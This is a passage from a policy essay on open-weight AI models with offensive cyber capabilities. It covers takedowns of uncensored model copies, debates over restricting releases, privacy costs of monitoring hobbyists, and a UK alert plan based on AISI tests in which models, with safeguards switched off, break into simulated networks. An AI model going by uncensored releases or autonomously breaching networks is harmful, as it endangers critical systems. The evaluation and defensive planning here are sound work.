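Community accounts made 73 repackaged copies of the uncensored model that Venice.ai commissioned. If each copy independently had a 95% chance of being removed, the chance of removing them all would be only about 2% (0.95⁷³ ≈ 0.02). The real chance is improved by one platform's ability to delete many copies at once, but the existence of uncounted copies on private disks greatly reduces it. Copies can also sit on several platforms at once, and both DeepNude and face-swapped videos kept spreading after their original sources shut down.

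Takedowns can still make a capability less convenient. Removing an uncensored model from Ollama's catalogue wouldn't stop a determined criminal, but it might well put off people who only use what they can install with one command. The number of new applications that appear after a takedown is a better measure of its effect than the number of files the platform deleted. None of the censuses measured this, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

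### Restricting, adapting or leaving models open

People who agree that the lag is shrinking disagree about what to do. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would try to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building in safeguards. The argument for restriction is strong where one attack could kill thousands or millions of people. A developer can't take back released weights, so waiting for proof of harm would mean acting too late to prevent it.

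Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts the danger but thinks restriction can't work for long. A government can limit who builds the most advanced model by concentrating on a few huge data centres, but keeping a fixed skill out of reach, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year because reproducing that skill keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

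Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it for defence. This would include training the operators of power and water systems, building new security tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She supports better forecasting and modest delays to open releases, since both lengthen the buffer. But she warns that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new dangers arrive at once.

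Others regard open models as beneficial overall. Moonshot argues that they help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. AISI lists private hosting, independence from a provider's changes, and safety research that needs the weights as benefits. NTIA said that a ban in 2024 would have cut off the evidence needed to judge the risks. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that made nuclear controls partly enforceable, and that rival states can match the frontier within months.

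Events in 2026 create problems for each position. American limits on American weights would not have stopped GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and NTIA had already said that restrictions depend heavily on international agreement. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI-driven technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. If those draft rules end up covering general models, they could affect open-weight cyber skills more than anything Washington does. The other position has trouble with the slow repairs after Mythos Preview, which show that a buffer doesn't produce adaptation by itself. A model that finds flaws helps defenders little if nobody has time to fix them.

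The practical disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Toner finds that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when pressed, mean delaying open releases by a year or two. A delay that short seems worth requesting for cyber capabilities, provided someone pays for security fixes in the meantime. The case for firmer limits is stronger in biology, where defences such as vaccines take longer to build and a single failure could be catastrophic.

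### The costs of watching

Monitoring hobbyists can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a forum has 100,000 members, ten of whom are planning crimes, and software flags 90% of those ten and 1% of everyone else. It will flag nine people who are planning crimes and about 1,000 who aren't, so fewer than one in a hundred flags will be correct. Trying to jailbreak a chatbot is also poor grounds for suspicion, since many ordinary users have done it.

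A team can run a warning system for capabilities without identifying anyone, because it only needs to record that a file exists, when it appeared and what it can do. It can collect uploads, code changes and test results, and discard usernames once it has checked that several reports came from different people. It should stay out of private servers, even though some of the best jailbreaks circulate there. Finding individual suspects is police work, which has its own legal limits, and combining it with capability monitoring would give hobbyists a good reason to stop publishing.

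That would also damage research. People alter models to study how safeguards fail, to test their employers' networks or to write fiction, and their uploads may look the same as a criminal's. If uploading such a model could put someone on a government list, cautious researchers would probably stop first. The public record would then contain fewer useful tests, and a larger share of the uploads would come from people who don't care about the consequences.

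Watching hobbyists can also mislead officials about where the danger comes from. Hobbyists are easy to observe because they publish, whereas companies release the base models and the most capable attackers stay hidden. Solaiman and colleagues recognised this bias in OpenAI's 2019 monitoring. A government that judged its success by how many hobbyist uploads it removed could remove many and still have almost no effect on when the next capability arrives.

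Toner expects that any lasting attempt to keep people from accessing a fixed level of AI capability would become more invasive and less effective every year, as ordinary computers became able to run models at that level. A team should therefore have to show that extra data improves its forecasts before it extends any monitoring.

### A monitoring plan for one capability

A team has to decide how sure it must be before it acts, and the answer depends on the cost of acting. If a response costs C and would prevent a loss of L when the danger is real, it is worth taking when the probability p of real danger satisfies:

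p > C / L

Suppose a warning to network operators costs £300,000, emergency repairs that interrupt services cost £15 million, and either would prevent £30 million of damage if the alarm is right. The warning is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being right, and the repairs if it has more than a 50% chance. In the earlier illustrative example, an unconfirmed alarm was right 31% of the time and a confirmed one 89%, so an unconfirmed alarm would justify only the warning, while a confirmed one would justify both.

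The capability in this plan is breaking into a reasonably well-defended company network without human help. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two closed OpenAI models had completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in every finished run. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never completed it. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public might not get the same help.

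Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest network, so no open-weight model was known to have the capability in early December. GPT-6 Astra was available by 23 October, when Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* compared K3.1 Pro with it. If the usual lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will most likely match it between late February and late May 2027. The plan below is for the UK, and its thresholds are illustrative.

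| Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of closed models | A model completes Zero Energy in at least half its attempts (already met) | National Cyber Security Centre | Brief operators of critical systems, fund repairs to shared software and rehearse recovery by the end of February 2027 |
| Launches with a promised date for the weights; support code for a large new model in llama.cpp | The model may exceed Kimi K3.1 Pro in cyber skills | AISI | Test it through the developer's service within five working days; if it completes Zero Energy even once, ask the developer to trim the skill or delay |
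| AISI's tests of downloaded weights | At least five completions in ten attempts | AISI, then the National Cyber Security Centre | Issue a public alert and start emergency repairs of critical systems |
| Altered copies, hosted services and catalogue entries | An altered copy or an unsupervised service passes the same test | National Cyber Security Centre | Extend the alert to smaller firms; ask hosts to check customers and catalogues to remove the entry |
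| Incident reports | Two confirmed attacks with such a model in 30 days | National Crime Agency | Send response teams, help victims and share the attackers' methods with other firms |

Hobbyist activity appears in two rows, and neither row leads to an expensive response without a test.

Suppose a Chinese company launches a model on Monday 1 March 2027 and promises to release the weights on 12 March. AISI tests the model by 8 March, and it completes Zero Energy in two of ten attempts. That is enough to ask for a delay, with four days left before the release, but the company declines. AISI then tests the downloaded weights with a better setup, and on 19 March the model succeeds in six of ten attempts. Date 2 was 12 March, so the final alarm has a lead time of minus seven days. Operators would still have had over three months to prepare, because the first threshold was met in December.

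Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds five times could have a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, so AISI should run more attempts whenever a result falls near the threshold. It should also record every alarm, including false alarms, and publish the results once a year.

The plan also needs an end date. If no open-weight model has passed the test by the end of August 2027, AISI could test less often and the centre could end the special briefings, while keeping the repairs and basic security measures in place. Throughout the plan, the team would delete usernames within 30 days of collecting them. It would drop the hobbyist indicators if they had not given AISI earlier notice than the developers' announcements.
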